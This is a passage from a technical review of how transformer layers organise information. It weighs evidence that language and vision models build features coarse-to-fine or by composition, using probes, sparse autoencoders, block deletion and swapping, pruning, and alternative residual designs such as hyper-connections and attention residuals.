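where $\phi^{(l)}_t$ is the standardised state of token $t$ at layer $l$. The sum over all distances rose with depth. Attention could cause some of this rise without finding any longer-lasting features, because its averaging makes tokens alike. When Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted each passage's average state, the sum roughly levelled off in the second half of the network. The evidence for a shift from local to global features is therefore strongest in the first half.

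BERT's attention heads show a different order. In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors each head produces for the 128 tokens of a text. In early layers, tokens with very similar vectors could be almost any distance apart. In the middle layers they were nearly always close together, and in the last layers the range widened slightly, mostly within sentences. These results don't necessarily contradict the others, because a head's output is only one contribution to the hidden state. An early head that averages over the whole text would give distant tokens similar vectors without encoding the text's topic.

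Some early features disappear and then return. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained autoencoders on individual layers of Pythia-12B and applied each one to the other layers in *The Birth of Knowledge*. Features from the first layers were active there, mostly became inactive in the middle layers and partly returned in the last ones. Features for school subjects such as history and business followed the same pattern. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that both the first and last layers represent details of individual tokens. If so, the middle layers don't simply add detail to a coarse early representation.

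But this method could miss features that are still present in the middle layers. Each autoencoder had 512 features and allowed only one to be active per input, so a feature would seem to vanish whenever another became stronger than it. It would also seem to vanish if the middle layers encoded the same information in a different direction. A separate probe for each layer could distinguish lost information from information encoded differently.

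### Vision: from patches to objects

Vision transformers can gather information from a whole image at once, so their early layers don't have to be local. In 2021, Raghu and colleagues found that some heads in the first layers attend mainly to nearby patches while others attend across the whole image. In later layers, nearly all heads attend widely. But the range of a head's attention doesn't determine what it encodes, since a head can use the whole image just to compute its average colour.

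*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained autoencoders on each layer of three vision transformers: one trained on labelled images, one without labels (DINOv2) and one on images with captions (CLIP). It then labelled about 6,600 features by hand, using the images and patches that activated each one most strongly.

Early features mostly responded to lines, colours and other patterns within a single patch. One responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner fell within one patch. At layer 5, another feature responded to the foreheads of many different animals. Features for objects and other meaningful content became more common in later layers. Early position features responded to particular rows, columns or patches, while later ones covered more diffuse areas.

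This local-to-global order looks more like composition than refinement. The labels are least certain in the middle layers, where people found the features harder to interpret. Some of those features seemed to represent the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene.

The researchers also tested whether early features contribute to later ones. They selected chains of features that affected the model's classification and removed the selected features from one layer at a time. Averaged over chains of different sizes, this reduced the activity of the linked features in later layers by about 54%, compared with 31–36% for randomly chosen features. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, but it doesn't prove that the model builds later features from earlier ones. The residual stream carries a feature forward, so removing it early can weaken the same feature in a later layer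 even if no block has built anything from it.

Neuron labels also become more varied and more specific with depth. In *From Colors to Classes*, the label "green" applied to 19 neurons in the first layer of a vision transformer trained on labelled images, while labels in later layers usually applied to only one or two neurons. Most labels in the late layers were for objects and living things. However, a late label such as "sparrow" is not a subcategory of an early label such as "green".

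Skean and colleagues tested five vision transformers on ImageNet, and in four of them the last layer was the most useful for classification, unlike in language models. The exception was AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image and did best in its middle layers. The training task therefore seems to matter more than whether the input is text or images. An image classifier can finish with the object class, but a model that predicts the next piece of its input has to return to local detail at the end.

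### Synthetic data with a known hierarchy

Researchers have to guess which features belong to which level in real text and images, but not in synthetic data with a known hierarchy. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) describes the random hierarchy model, which generates such data. A hidden symbol at the top of a tree produces a pair of symbols, each of these produces another pair, and so on down to the tokens in the bottom row. Each pair has only one possible parent, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the top symbol.

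Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a 5-block transformer on such sequences, which had 32 tokens and five levels of rules. The model read from left to right, so each position could use only the tokens up to that point. For every layer and position, they measured which hidden symbols best accounted for the hidden state. The main results for three positions were:

| Layer | Position 2 | Position 4 | Position 8 |
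|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Token 2 | Token 4 | Token 8 |
| 1 | Parent of tokens 1–2 | Parent of tokens 3–4 | Parent of tokens 7–8 |
| 2 | Parent of tokens 1–2 | Grandparent of tokens 1–4 | Grandparent of tokens 5–8 |
| 3 | Parent of tokens 1–2 | Grandparent of tokens 1–4 | Great-grandparent of tokens 1–8 |

The first two blocks each computed one level of the tree. After that, the blocks matched the levels less exactly, and layer 3 already contained partial information about the next level up.

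In *How transformers learn structured data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) found the same upward order in a model that reads in both directions. The model had four blocks with one attention head each, and it learned to fill in a missing token in sequences of 16. Early blocks attended to neighbouring tokens and later ones to larger groups. The researchers trained a probe for each combination of layer and tree level. Probes were accurate up to the level that matched the layer's depth and got worse above it. All the probes had the same amount of training data, so this difference between layers couldn't have come from the probes learning the tree themselves.

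Garnier-Brun and colleagues also used a method they call hierarchical filtering to control how far dependencies in the data reached. When they made blocks of four tokens independent of each other except through the top symbol, the model's attention patterns spanned only about four tokens. The order across layers therefore depends on the structure of the data, and the architecture doesn't impose it.

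These models move from fine to coarse scale across their layers, and they can also discard detail along the way. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues changed the tokens under a hidden symbol in two ways. When they replaced the symbol itself, the last layer's state changed a great deal. When they kept the symbol but chose a different rule for producing its pair, the state of a trained model barely changed. That state encoded the broad symbol but little about the particular tokens beneath it, whereas a coarse-to-fine model would add detail to the broad symbol. Their simplified transformer had no MLPs, and its equations include no residual connections, which could have preserved more detail.

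The data leave these models little choice about the order. In the random hierarchy model, the average squared correlation between a token and a hidden symbol $d$ levels above it is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{m^{d}}$$

where $m$ is the number of rules per symbol. With the 8 rules that Cagnetta and Acevedo used, a token's link to the top of the tree, five levels up, is 4,096 times weaker than its link to its parent. A single token reveals almost nothing about the broadest symbol, so the model has to combine tokens first. Real data often contain shortcuts. The word "airport" suggests a text's topic by itself, and a patch of feathers is enough to suggest a bird. The synthetic studies show that transformers can build upwards layer by layer when the data require it, but a model of real text may find some broad categories at once.

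### General and specific categories

Researchers have not established whether "bird" becomes readable at a shallower layer than "sparrow". Results on synthetic data, where hidden symbols become readable from the bottom of the hierarchy up, don't answer this. A higher symbol in that data covers a longer stretch of tokens than the symbols below it, while "bird" and "sparrow" can describe the same part of an image.

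*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes close to testing the coarse-to-fine question directly by comparing features from the layers of DINOv2 with ImageNet's tree of categories. It found that the token used for classification gained category information at every layer. This could happen whether information about broad categories improves before, after or together with information about specific ones.

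A single layer can represent both broad and fine categories. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) taught two small language models an additional taxonomy, then grouped the hidden states of its members at layer 8, out of 12 layers in one model and 16 in the other. The groups reproduced the entire tree, including its broad and fine branches, but only after the models had learned the taxonomy. This result does not show whether the broad or the fine branches became readable first.

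Broad categories also tend to be further apart in the hidden space. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found that the directions with the most variation separate broad branches of a word taxonomy, while directions with less variation separate finer ones. The paper attributes this to how often words appear near each other in text. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* describes a similar pattern, in which combining more directions divides words into narrower groups. Either pattern could make probe results suggest a coarse-to-fine order across layers, though neither is itself such an order.

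Suppose that two broad categories lie 4 units apart along one direction, two specific categories lie 1 unit apart along another, and random noise has a standard deviation of 1 along each. The best probe would be right about 98% of the time for the broad pair and 69% for the specific pair. If later blocks only halved the noise, these figures would rise to nearly 100% and 84%. The broad distinction would seem to be complete early and the specific one to develop later, even though both were present from the start. A fair comparison would use the same number of classes at each level and report the distance between classes relative to the noise.

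*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* found that specific information became readable before broader categories in the model InternVL, at least through the model's vocabulary, which points away from a coarse-to-fine order. The study tested how well the strength of a label in the image tokens predicted whether the model would classify the image correctly, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score for the specific scene was already 0.63 at the first layer and peaked at about 0.79. The score for the broader category began near chance and reached 0.85 only around layers 25 to 28.

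To test whether specific categories depend on broad ones, researchers could remove from an early layer the directions that distinguish birds from other animals, then check whether later layers still distinguish sparrows from finches. That distinction should weaken if the model reaches "sparrow" by refining "bird", but largely remain if the model recognises sparrows directly from their beaks and feathers.

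## Removing, reordering and isolating layers

Probes and lenses can show that a hidden state contains some information, but not that the rest of the model needs it. To test this, researchers change a block and measure the effects later in the model. The simplest change is to delete block $l$, so that the next block receives $h_{l-1}$ instead of $h_l$. This removes the block's update from the final sum and gives every later block a different input. The later updates stay the same if blocks make independent edits, but change if blocks build on each other's results, and these changes can do more harm than the loss of the deleted update.

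In most of these tests, "coarse" means a rough guess at the output. If late blocks only refine that guess, deleting one should make it slightly worse. Deleting a block that later blocks depend on should do much more damage. Both results are hard to interpret. Deletion produces hidden states that never occurred in training, which may itself cause some of the damage. If deletion has little effect, the block may have contributed little, or other blocks may have compensated for its absence.

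### Deleting and swapping single blocks

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted the blocks of eight GPT-2 and Pythia models one at a time, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring blocks. The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions without retraining. That range must exclude the first block, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two blocks did similar damage in some models.

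Swapping two adjacent middle blocks did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that their order matters less than their presence. This is consistent with blocks making independent edits, but a swap moves each block by only one place, so a block that uses a result from ten blocks earlier would still have it as input.

A swap also doesn't show whether two blocks do the same job. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) tested this by replacing one block's weights with a copy of another's, so that one block ran twice and the other not at all. In the 24-block GPT-2 Medium, copying changed the predictions only slightly for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs, with an average KL divergence below 0.10. In Qwen3-8B, the average for neighbouring pairs was 1.13. Swapping never did more harm than copying, and in two Pythia models the gap between the two tests widened during training.

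This fits poorly with the averaging account, under which one block should be able to replace another. A copied block might do harm only because it runs at the wrong depth, but swapping two blocks puts both at the wrong depth and does less harm. Neighbouring blocks in Qwen3-8B therefore seem to do different jobs.

From their deletion tests and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models work in four stages:

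| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Attention favours nearby tokens; deleting the first block is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | Probes for word meaning do best; the logit lens is still uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next words | Neurons that promote particular words become common |
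| Residual sharpening | Suppress unlikely words | Neurons that suppress words outnumber those that promote them |

Only the last two stages resemble coarse-to-fine refinement of a guess. The first two build the information that the guess depends on. For instance, in the middle layers, before the logit lens showed a confident prediction, a probe could best distinguish the "bank" of a river from a "bank" that someone robbed.

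The evidence for the last stage, sharpening, is mixed. When the researchers ran five consecutive blocks from the second half twice, predictions became more confident, and repeating blocks at 80–90% of the model's depth also improved benchmark scores. But Curth and colleagues found that most models lose confidence in their final layers, which doesn't fit sharpening. Lad and colleagues caution that the stages have no clear boundaries, that several can occur in one block, and that individual tokens may follow other paths.

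### Which later blocks notice

Csordás and colleagues measured how much later blocks depend on earlier ones. They again gave Llama 3.1 70B ten maths word problems, but now skipped one block at a time and compared each later block's new update $\bar{u}_l$ with its original one:

$$\frac{\|u_l - \bar{u}_l\|}{\|u_l\|}$$

For each pair of blocks they kept the largest value over all tokens and problems, in case a dependence appears only rarely.

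Skipping a block in the first half of the model could greatly change the updates made by later blocks. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but affected the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an early block. In another test, a block was skipped only for tokens up to a chosen position. Skipping a block in the second half this way had almost no effect on the tokens after that position, except for a few blocks at the very top of the model.

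The logit lens supports the same division, since its predictions began to approach the model's final prediction at about the depth where blocks stopped having much effect on later tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the layers gathers and combines information, while the second half makes separate adjustments to the current token's prediction.

Two other factors could produce part of this pattern. First, updates in the second half of this model are small relative to the hidden state, so removing one barely changes the direction of the next block's input. The next block's output might then change little, even if that block depends heavily on the one before it. Second, what a late block writes for one token has few chances to reach later tokens. Block 75's output, for example, can reach them only through attention in blocks 76 to 80. This second factor can't explain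 why the influence on later tokens drops halfway through the model, when about 40 blocks remain.

The pattern of independent adjustments in the last layers isn't universal either, and Qwen 3 32B showed nearly the reverse. Its early blocks seemed to work independently and leave their results in the residual stream. Blocks began to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40, and a single block collected most of it.

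In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) repeated the skipping tests on Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models and found that later computation depended most on the middle layers. To see what those layers compute, they used sequences that share a pattern but no words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a probe to recognise the pattern from a block's updates on one set of words and tested it on the other. The probe worked best in the middle layers, where the words were harder to decode. A pattern such as "first and last match" relates several tokens, so the middle layers' computation looks more like composition than the correction of a rough guess.

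The middle blocks matter much more here than in Lad and colleagues' experiments, where deleting them had little effect. The choice of text probably explains much of the difference, since ordinary web text contains many words that are easy to predict, while one wrong intermediate result can ruin the answer to a maths problem.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If models compose results across layers, a problem with more steps should need more layers, because each step has to wait for the one before. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score. Let $e_l$ be the effect of skipping block $l$ on later tokens. The score is the average block number, weighted by effect:

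$$d = \sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_{m=1}^{L} e_m}$$

If only blocks 10 and 30 mattered, and mattered equally, the score would be 20. The score should rise if harder problems make more use of deep blocks. It didn't rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems, or with the number of facts the model had to chain together to answer a question. The researchers used 20 examples per level.

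They also replaced one token's hidden state with an uninformative average at different depths, to test how far into the model that state still affected the output. In an arithmetic problem, the tokens for every step mattered until about the middle of the model. If the model computed the steps one after another across its layers, the numbers for later steps would have mattered until deeper layers than those for earlier steps.

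In a third test, Csordás and colleagues compared a shallow model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with a deeper one, Qwen 2.5 14B. For every pairing of a layer in one with a layer in the other, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's hidden state from the smaller one's. The best matches were at the same relative depth, so a state halfway through the small model best predicted the state halfway through the large one. Under strict composition, the best matches would be at the same layer number. The researchers conclude that the deeper model stretches the same computation over more layers.

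The linear maps are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. They show which layers correspond best, but their predictions are imperfect, and some of the error could come from new computation in the larger model. The test also covers only one pair of models.

Curth and colleagues revisited the question with problems whose difficulty they could control exactly. Each problem was a short story about a family that chained together 2 to 10 relationships, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth". The model then had to complete a sentence with one word, here "daughter". Csordás and colleagues had instead averaged over all the tokens of longer answers, which could hide extra computation on the few tokens that need it.

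In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also solved few of the problems. The researchers then changed one relationship in a story and restored the original hidden state at one token and layer to locate the information about that relationship. This information usually began moving to other tokens at an earlier layer in longer stories. The models therefore spread the work over more layers for longer stories, partly by starting earlier.

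Fine-tuning made the effect clearer. When the researchers retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, answers to harder stories emerged at later layers, especially in the larger models. These models lost their general language ability and did badly on chains longer than those in training. Models trained only through small additions to the attention weights kept their language ability and handled the longer chains. They too used more layers to combine information in harder stories, but their answers appeared in the logit lens at about the same depth whatever the difficulty.

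In a similar result outside their main tests, Csordás and colleagues found that small transformers they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps. The architecture therefore doesn't require models to use a fixed depth. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general language model may have less room to adapt because it needs some of its layers for other work, such as assembling words from tokens.

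Needing extra depth for harder problems doesn't prove composition, though, because Newton's method also needs more steps when its first estimate is worse. The tracing results are stronger evidence here than the logit lens because they show when the model combines information from different sentences, while the logit lens shows only when an answer becomes readable.

### Pruning by similarity

Much of the interest in deleting blocks came from attempts to make models smaller. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored each block by how much it changed the direction of the hidden state:

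$$\text{score}_l = 1 - \text{average of } \cos(h_{l-1}, h_l)$$

They then deleted the blocks with the lowest scores. After losing 10 of its 40 blocks, Llama 2 13B scored 52.2 on the MMLU exam benchmark, down from 55.0. (The paper's main results table gives a smaller drop, to 54.7.)

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed whole runs of consecutive layers. They chose the run whose input and output had the smallest angle between them, then fine-tuned the model a little to repair the damage. Llama 2 70B could lose up to roughly half its layers before its exam scores collapsed. The most expendable layers were usually deep ones, though not the last.

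Exam scores are a forgiving measure, so these results are only weak evidence that deep layers add nothing but fine detail. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly as long as it gives the right letter the highest probability, however distorted the other probabilities are. In the same pruned Llama 2 70B, the average loss on ordinary text rose steadily with every layer removed, and accuracy on maths problems fell from the start. In Men and colleagues' experiments, deleting about 27% of Llama 2 7B lowered its MMLU score only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

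In Llama 2 7B, the last block was important mainly because of its MLP. Deleting the whole block raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Deleting only the MLP raised it to 12.4, while deleting only the attention part had almost no effect. Men and colleagues suggest that this MLP works as part of the output classifier.

Later work showed that similarity can mislead about which blocks can be removed. Hinostroza and colleagues proved that, for any dataset of distinct inputs and any score above zero, however small, it is possible to construct a transformer that answers every question correctly and has one block with exactly that score, while all its other blocks score higher. Deleting the lowest-scoring block makes every answer wrong.

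The construction relies on a "snowball effect", in which a later block amplifies a small change made by an earlier one. Suppose the hidden state is (10, 0), and a block adds (0, 0.1) for "yes" and (0, −0.1) for "no". The cosine between its input and output is 0.99995. If a later block multiplies the second number by 1,000, the answer dominates the state. Without the first block, the later one would have nothing to amplify. Yet other blocks can score as more important by making large changes in directions that don't affect the answer.

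Real models behave similarly. Layer 16 of OLMo, an open language model, has a very low score, but removing it cuts average accuracy across ten datasets by 66%. On a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy falls to chance. A middle block's cosine similarity correlated at best moderately with the damage from deleting it (−0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo).

A block's importance also depends on the task, so no single ranking of blocks by importance applies to every task. OLMo lost about 41% of its accuracy on one maths dataset and about 1% on a programming dataset when block 14 was removed. Removing block 23 of Mistral improved maths accuracy by about 25%.

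Results from choosing which blocks to remove by measured accuracy instead of similarity weaken Gromov and colleagues' claim that any pruning harms reasoning. Llama 3 8B kept over 75% accuracy on a common-sense reasoning benchmark after 22% of its layers were removed, and removing two blocks barely affected its maths. Hinostroza and colleagues also found that fine-tuning erases most of the difference between pruning methods when only a quarter of the layers are removed. Even models with randomly chosen blocks removed recovered about as well. A pruned model's performance after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about what the removed blocks did in the original.

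### Computation that needs several blocks together

Deleting one block mixes the loss of its own update with the changes it causes in later ones. Kim and Lim separate these. Their $\delta_{ij}$, the difference that block $i$ makes to the update of a later block $j$, can also be calculated by running the blocks in every combination. Write $F^{\{i,j\}}(h)$ for the state after both blocks have acted on $h$, and $F^{\{i\}}(h)$ and $F^{\{j\}}(h)$ for the state after only one has. Then

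$$\delta_{ij}(h) = F^{\{i,j\}}(h) - F^{\{i\}}(h) - F^{\{j\}}(h) + h$$

Suppose a hidden state is a single number, $h = 1$, block $i$ adds 2, and block $j$ adds the square of its input. Block $i$ alone gives 3, and block $j$ alone gives 2. Applying $i$ and then $j$ gives 3 + 9 = 12. The joint part is 12 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 8, which is the 9 that block $j$ adds after block $i$ minus the 1 it adds alone. If block $j$ always added 4 instead, the joint part would be 7 − 3 − 5 + 1 = 0, and the blocks would be independent.

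For a larger set of blocks $T$, the same idea removes everything that any smaller set can produce:

$$U_T(h) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, F^S(h)$$

To compare models, Kim and Lim divide the length of $U_T$ by the length of the last block's actual update. In the example this gives 8/9, or about 0.89. The ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a share of the update.

They applied this to runs of two to six neighbouring blocks in seven models, which gives 35 combinations of model and run length. The joint part grew during pretraining in all 35. Four of the models show the range, with each entry giving the ratio at the first available checkpoint and at the last:

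| Model | Two blocks | Three blocks | Six blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

In a trained model, removing a block typically changes the next block's update by more than half of that update's length. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each block refines the representation independently. Blocks depend on each other somewhat even before training, since random blocks also respond to their inputs, but training increased this dependence by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

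The six-block figures are less reliable. Here $U_T$ adds and subtracts 32 versions of the last block's update, each computed after a different selection of the earlier blocks. If each version had an unrelated deviation 0.2 times as long as the actual update, the deviations alone would add up to about $0.2 \times \sqrt{32}$, or 1.1, times the length of that update. Kim and Lim acknowledge that skipping blocks creates unfamiliar states, and trained blocks may well produce such deviations when given such states.

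To test whether the joint part, $U_T$, affects predictions, they also subtracted it from the residual stream after the last block of the set during a normal forward pass. They compared the result with subtracting a random vector of the same length. Removing $U_T$ did more harm than removing the random vector in all 35 cases. For sets of three consecutive blocks in Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, against 2.0 for the random vector. In Amber-7B the factors were only 1.8 and 1.05.

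A random vector is a weak baseline because, in thousands of dimensions, it mostly misses the few directions that later blocks use. Subtracting an equally long piece of the last block's independent update might also do great harm. The test shows that the joint part matters to the model, but not that it matters more than what blocks contribute separately.

In all seven models, blocks with more similar hidden states tended to have a smaller joint part of their computation. But in Amber-7B, similarity was a poor guide to which blocks could be removed with least harm. Removing the pair of neighbouring blocks most similar by CKA raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the least similar pair raised it only to 26.9.

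In Pythia-410M, the dependence became concentrated early in the model, just after the first blocks. Removing blocks 5 to 8, where it was strongest, raised perplexity from 35 to about 16,000, whereas removing blocks 18 to 21, where it was weakest, raised it to 156. This roughly agrees with Csordás and colleagues' finding that Llama's early blocks rely on each other, while its late blocks make more independent adjustments. Many late blocks may therefore make independent refinements, but the early ones do not.

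Later layers would also depend on earlier ones if each layer corrected the previous result, as in Newton's method. Whether the process is coarse to fine depends on whether the earlier result is a rough version of the final one or an ingredient of it. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) found an ingredient. In a task with three inputs, it isolated the part of the hidden state that combines the first two and removed it at layer 15. The part that combines all three normally forms at layer 18, but after the removal it did not form there. It partly recovered in later layers without reaching its usual strength, so the model had another, less effective way to reach the answer.

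## Training models with different residual connections and heads

Deleting a block from a trained model gives later blocks unfamiliar hidden states. Training a new model with different connections avoids this problem. If ordinary residual addition makes the changes in late layers small, a different rule for combining updates should alter how the size of the changes varies across layers. Most of these experiments test whether large changes come before small ones, which is one meaning of "coarse to fine", though one reads predictions from each layer. Experiments on attention heads measure how far back in the text each layer attends, so they bear on global structure.

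### Hyper-connections

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the single residual stream with several parallel ones, usually four. The model starts with identical copies of the embedding. Each attention part or MLP then reads a weighted mix of the streams, computes one update and writes it to every stream with a separate weight. The streams also mix with each other. If $H$ is a table with one stream in each row, the rule for part $l$ is

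$$H_l = A_l H_{l-1} + \beta_l\, F_l\big(\text{Norm}(\alpha_l^\top H_{l-1})\big)$$

Here $F_l$ is the attention or MLP part, $\alpha_l$ and $\beta_l$ hold the reading and writing weights, and the matrix $A_l$ mixes the streams. The model learns $\alpha_l$, $\beta_l$ and $A_l$, and in the version that worked best it also adjusts them for each token. After the last block it adds the streams together. With one stream and every weight equal to 1, the rule is ordinary pre-norm.

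The mixing matrix $A_l$ lets a model shrink the accumulated hidden state before adding an update. An orthogonal update a tenth as long as the hidden state turns it by only 5.7 degrees, but if $A_l$ first shrinks the state to a fifth of its length, the same update turns it by 27 degrees. With a single stream, this would weaken all the old information relative to the new, but a second stream can keep the old information at full strength. Several streams seem to be necessary. In language models with about 1 billion parameters, Zhu and colleagues measured a validation loss of 2.811 with ordinary connections, 2.819 with one adjustable stream and 2.781 with four.

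They also worked out how much each layer's input draws on every earlier update. Layers relied mostly on the few layers just before them, but many also drew on the first layers. The embedding contributed to most layers' inputs, but this model learned to leave it almost entirely out of the final state. The embedding represents the current word, so it is a poor first estimate of the next one.

The mixing matrices can make training unstable because a stream's contents pass through every later matrix. If each matrix amplified them by 10%, they would be about 3,000 times as large after 84 matrices. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *mHC* a peak amplification of about this size in a 27-billion-parameter model, whose loss suddenly rose around training step 12,000.

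Their version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections or mHC, requires every entry of $A_l$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. The model gets such a matrix by making all the entries positive and then rescaling the rows and columns in turn, 20 times. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can't amplify them, however many steps there are. The measured peak fell to about 1.6, slightly above 1 because 20 rounds of rescaling only approximately satisfy the constraint. The 27-billion-parameter model finished with a loss 0.021 below that of an ordinary residual model.

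A model with several residual streams may still work much like one with a single stream. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that after an early stage, the matrices that mix the streams often leave each one nearly unchanged. They also found that most of the signal and interpretable features gather in one dominant stream.

### Attention residuals

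Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, proposed a larger change, which removes the running sum altogether. Each part of a block builds its input by choosing among all the earlier updates, much as an attention head chooses among tokens. In the form that *Depth Memory* (2026) gives, with slightly different notation, the input to part $l$ is

$$x_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} w_{l,i}\, v_i, \qquad w_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_l \cdot \text{Norm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} \exp\big(q_l \cdot \text{Norm}(v_j)\big)}$$

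where $v_0$ is the embedding and $v_i$ is the update from part $i$. The learned vector $q_l$ is the same for every token, but the weights vary between tokens because the updates do.

As Raschka points out in an explainer also called *Attention Residuals*, training starts with every $q_l$ at zero, which gives all the sources equal weight. The input is then the ordinary residual sum divided by the number of terms. Normalisation removes that factor, so an untrained model gives each part the same input as pre-norm would, and any later difference comes from training. Because the weights sum to 1, the input cannot be longer than the longest source. A late update can dominate the next input instead of adding a little to a very long vector.

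Storing every update takes a lot of memory. Block attention residuals use less by adding updates in the usual way within each block (here, a group of consecutive layers) and storing one sum per block. Each layer then attends to the embedding, the sums of finished blocks and the running sum of its own block.

### Comparing layers without a single residual stream

In both new designs, the difference between successive states is no longer just the update, so similarity between layers means something different than in an ordinary transformer.

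With attention residuals, the input can change between layers even when the stored information doesn't. Suppose two earlier updates have equal length and are at right angles. One layer gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The cosine between the two layers' inputs is 0.22, although both inputs combine the same two updates.

When a model has several residual streams, a researcher can compare the mix of streams that each layer reads, the sum of the streams, or all the streams concatenated. Zhu and colleagues compared the inputs of successive layers and found much lower cosine similarity than in a pre-norm model. They suggest that each layer has more effect, but the inputs could also differ because the layers read different streams.

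When the streams are joined, the longest has the most influence on the cosine. If one stream has length 10 and stays the same while three streams of length 1 each turn by 90 degrees, the joined cosine is 0.97. If all four had equal length, it would be 0.25. The joined cosine can also exaggerate change. If two streams of equal length are at right angles and the mixing matrix swaps them, the joined cosine drops to 0, even though the sum of the streams is unchanged and later layers could read the same information by swapping their reading weights. CKA would be 1, since swapping streams is a kind of rotation.

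### Ten designs at the same size

In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten designs in models with about 400 million parameters. They varied the shape from 16 blocks with hidden states of 1,216 numbers to 70 blocks with hidden states of 640 numbers. They trained each model on about 8 billion tokens of educational web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

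The table gives their results for three designs. The last two columns cover only the final three quarters of a 32-block model. "Strong dependence" is the share of block pairs in which skipping the earlier block changes the later one's update by more than 45%. "Order matters" is the share of pairs in which swapping the two blocks changes the loss by more than 15%.

| Design | Loss, 16 blocks | Loss, 32 blocks | Strong dependence | Order matters |
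|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | about 1% | about 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | about 7% | about 35% |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | about 16% | about 46% |

Making the model deeper and narrower made ordinary pre-norm worse but improved the other two designs, which kept getting better up to 70 blocks. Deeper models of the same size need more computation, but that doesn't explain the improvement, because the deeper pre-norm models also used more and did worse. Designs that changed only the normalisation or scaling, including Peri-LN, gained little or nothing from extra depth.

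The similarity profiles also differed. In the pre-norm model, successive hidden states became steadily more alike with depth, while with hyper-connections and attention residuals they kept changing by larger and less regular amounts. Wang and colleagues interpret the pre-norm pattern as a series of small refinements, but accumulation alone would produce much of it. On their measure, the angle between states as a fraction of 180 degrees, the orthogonal-update baseline falls from 0.25 between blocks 1 and 2 to 0.06 between blocks 31 and 32.

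Block attention residuals accumulate updates only within groups of layers. States changed smoothly within each group, where similarity was high, and sharply at the boundaries, where a new sum began. This is good evidence that much of the smooth change across an ordinary transformer's layers comes from the running sum itself. Jiang and colleagues had already shown, using small networks without skip connections, that these connections affect what similarity measures detect.

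The profile also depends on other choices, such as the learning rate. Wang and colleagues used the same rate for all the angle measurements because changing it noticeably altered the learned representations.

The swap results provide evidence that doesn't rely on comparing hidden states. Late blocks in the pre-norm model were largely interchangeable, as the averaging account predicts, while those in the other two models much more often had to run in a particular order. So transformers don't always have interchangeable late blocks. The dependence scores are harder to compare between designs because their formula subtracts successive hidden states, which isolates a block's update only when the model has an ordinary residual sum. The percentages also depend on the chosen cutoffs, and most pairs fell below them in every design.

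Removing a single block from the model with hyper-connections affected its accuracy on easy science questions much as it did in the pre-norm model. The first block mattered most, and most later ones mattered little. Late blocks under hyper-connections can therefore depend on their order without being individually essential, at least for a multiple-choice test. With full attention residuals, a wider range of blocks mattered, especially the first and last.

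Wang and colleagues also used the logit lens, which tests for coarseness in the sense of a rough guess. Predictions moved steadily towards the final one in both the pre-norm model and the model with hyper-connections, though early predictions were further from it with hyper-connections. Progress was much less steady with full attention residuals, even though that model had a lower loss than the pre-norm one, so a model apparently doesn't need predictions that improve at every layer to perform well.

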